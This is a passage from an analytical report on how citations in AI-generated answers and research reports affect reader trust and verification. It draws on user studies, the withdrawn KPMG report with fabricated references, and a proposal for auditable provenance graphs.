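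Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from citations, about 0.4 points, is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one.

The paper also concludes that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. In its regression, citations add 0.39 points and making them random subtracts 0.27, so random citations are only 0.13 points better than none. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

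*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used a much larger sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants saw Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The wording of each answer stayed the same while its presentation varied. References increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Trust was no lower when a reference was broken or invented.

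In seven of the nine answers, the version with bad references changed only one reference. In the other two, Google's original references were already invented. The experiment therefore shows mainly that people don't react to one bad link among several. They might react differently if every link were bad.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on a public website. Users asked their own questions, compared answers from two anonymous models, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit higher on the study's normalized citation scale than an otherwise equal answer should win about 55 percent of the votes that aren't ties.

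For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Like many unsupported citations in research reports, some of the irrelevant ones led to pages on a related topic, and others were attached to claims that differed subtly from what the page said.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more votes, and they have more room for citations. The judge may also have labeled some good citations irrelevant. LLM judges often make this error, and it would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. Still, the votes provide no evidence that users penalized irrelevant citations.

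### How often readers check

In the trial by Ding and colleagues, participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent).

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. They interacted most with ChatGPT's references but clicked only about 12 percent of them. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but larger studies also find that most people don't check sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), the 308 participants in an experiment opened at least one source in 22 to 28 percent of the tasks that offered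 any.

Experts don't always check citations either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references, and 13 of 75 authors said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. Fortune (2026) reported that invented citations had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What happens when they do check

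When participants in the trial by Ding and colleagues checked an answer with random citations, they gave it an average trust rating of 7.55. That is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so random citations seem to stop raising trust once people check them. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, which would also lower the average.

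Checking a random citation didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers less. By contrast, peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said their trust in citations changed after they saw citations misused. A reviewer who has read the cited paper has stronger evidence of a problem than someone who has only seen a web address.

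Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. They asked participants difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them an AI answer that was right or wrong, with or without an explanation and three links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When the AI's answer was wrong, the pages tended to contradict it, so the links were much like unsupported citations. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

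| AI answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Links to accurate pages helped people reject wrong answers, even though most participants never opened them. But at least two thirds still gave the wrong answer when a linked page probably had the correct one. A research report most resembles the answers that came with an explanation, and for those, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only six points.

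In the experiment, one participant called the absence of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Yet participants agreed with wrong answers most often when there were no links, so a visible lack of sources protects only readers who act on it. Agreement rates were high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

### The time it takes to verify a claim

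For readers who check claims, we can compare missing and unsupported citations by how much time each takes. Suppose a reader needs 2 minutes to open a cited page and find the relevant passage, and 15 minutes to research a claim from scratch. These numbers are invented, but researching from scratch usually takes much longer.

A claim with a good citation takes 2 minutes to verify and an uncited claim takes 15. A claim with an unsupported citation takes 17, because the reader opens the page, finds nothing and has to start again. If *s* is the share of citations that support their claims, the average time for a cited claim is

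minutes per claim = 2 + 15 × (1 − *s*)

This is less than 15 minutes if *s* is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13 percent. Even a badly cited report can therefore save time for someone who verifies everything. LangChain's agent, with an estimated 8 percent on DeepResearch Bench, may be an exception. The threshold would be lower if pages that don't support a claim still help readers find one that does.

Most readers don't verify every citation, but they can check a sample. Suppose 40 percent of a report's citations are unsupported and the failures are independent. The chance that ten randomly chosen citations are all supported is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the reader recognizes only 70 percent of the bad citations they open, the chance of finding none in ten checks is 0.72¹⁰, or about 3.7 percent. At 2 minutes each, ten checks take 20 minutes.

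The reader should choose the citations at random from the whole report. Errors can cluster, for instance if one sub-agent mixed up its sources, so ten citations from a single section might all be correct even if many others in the report are wrong.

Spot checks are much less effective at showing that a report is good than at showing that it is bad. If 10 percent of the citations are unsupported, a reader who checks ten will find none of the bad ones 35 percent of the time. Spot checks also don't fix the rest of a bad report. If 40 of a report's 100 citations are unsupported, a reader who checks ten will find four of them on average, leaving 36 among the 90 unchecked.

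A report without citations gives the reader no links to check. The reader can still pick ten claims and research them, but this takes 150 minutes, compared with 20 if the claims had links. The result is also harder to interpret, because failing to find a source doesn't show that a claim is false.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies in different countries use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) examines the KPMG report's 45 citations. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in finding errors, but it published its verdict on each citation.

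GPTZero judged five citations accurate. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had errors such as an altered title or the wrong author, and 12 were too vague to trace. For the 33 traceable citations, GPTZero also judged whether the source supported KPMG's text. The table combines both sets of verdicts.

| Details of the reference | Source supports the text | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
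|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Hallucination" | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported the text, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations. A program that checks only titles and authors would have missed much of the problem. Citation faithfulness was 47 percent for the 33 traceable citations.

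Some of the mismatches are obvious once a reader opens the source. For KPMG's claims about AI agents at a Japanese railway company, the best match was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. For its claims about the telecom company KPN, the source refers to human agents rather than AI agents.

KPMG's report contained partly fabricated references and cited real sources that didn't support its text. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG withdrew the report, as Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

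It is unclear whether a research agent was involved. Because people rarely paraphrase titles so consistently, GPTZero suspects that KPMG's authors used an AI research tool and didn't check its output. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the system and the extent of AI use as unconfirmed. The case is good evidence of the harm unsupported citations can do, but not of how often research agents produce them.

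The errors also reached people who had never opened the report. It was online for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings, and in that time trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered it. GPTZero also found that ChatGPT and Gemini cited it.

### The case for auditability

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that once agents can write reports easily, most of the effort goes into tracing claims to their evidence. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use only the report, its cited sources and a structured record of how the agent reached each claim. If they have to repeat the research or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent is not auditable.

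The structured record, called a provenance graph, connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, and labels each connection, for example as "supports" or "contradicts". In the Veldmark example, the graph would connect the transport office's page to the claim that bus trips rose 18 percent. If the agent had also read an article that put the rise at 8 percent, the graph would record the contradiction.

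Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims
- provenance soundness = citations whose source implies the claim ÷ all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources
- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

The first two resemble claim attribution and citation faithfulness. Audit effort is the most useful addition because it directly measures the reader's work. But its definition assumes the expert has the claim's sources. For an uncited claim, an evaluator would have to time a search for sources. Leaving such claims out could make a report with two good citations and 38 uncited claims look quick to audit.

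The paper also suggests estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. A claim with one unsupported citation would get a low estimate, although it takes longer to verify than a claim with no citation.

The definition of auditability has a similar problem. An agent can write a report in minutes, so hardly any report would pass if we compared the time needed to check it with the time the agent took to write it. It is better to compare checking time with the time a person would need to do the research, as Rasheed and colleagues do in their examples.

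They also respond to several objections. One is that better models will make provenance unnecessary. They reply that readers need it even when a report is correct, because someone relying on a conclusion drawn from dozens of papers has to know which paper supports which part. Another is that provenance graphs cost too much. They reply that checking claims by hand can cost more than generating the claims, while a program can check a graph in milliseconds per claim.

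The second reply depends on the graph being accurate. If a model wrongly labels a connection "supports", the graph repeats the unsupported citation in a more formal way. The paper is a position paper and doesn't test whether provenance graphs help readers find errors.

### When an uncited report is still useful

Missing citations don't make a report inaccurate, as the results for Smolagents and *ReportBench* showed, and cited claims can be false.

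Miroyan and colleagues also had users compare one model's answers with and without web search, in a general chat setting with the citations hidden. Of 544 votes, 143 favored the version with search, 156 favored the version without it and 245 were ties. For factual questions, users preferred the version with search even though they couldn't see its sources. But these votes measure preference, and users may have preferred some wrong answers.

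Whether accuracy without citations is enough depends on the task. Suppose a report makes 40 uncited claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true. On average two are false, and nothing in the report shows which ones. That may be acceptable if the reader wants an overview of an unfamiliar subject, ideas to explore or terms to search for. It may also be acceptable if the reader knows the field well enough to spot mistakes, or will test the result anyway, for example by running code.

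Auditability matters more when readers will publish the claims, defend them to others or base a high-stakes decision on them. A doctor comparing treatments needs to know which study a figure comes from, even if the figure is correct. For such tasks, an uncited report can at best give readers leads to research.

Unsupported citations do less harm when a reader only wants an overview, but a reader who copies them into other work can pass on false claims that appear to have a source. Claims copied from an uncited report can also be false, but the next reader will at least see that they have no source.
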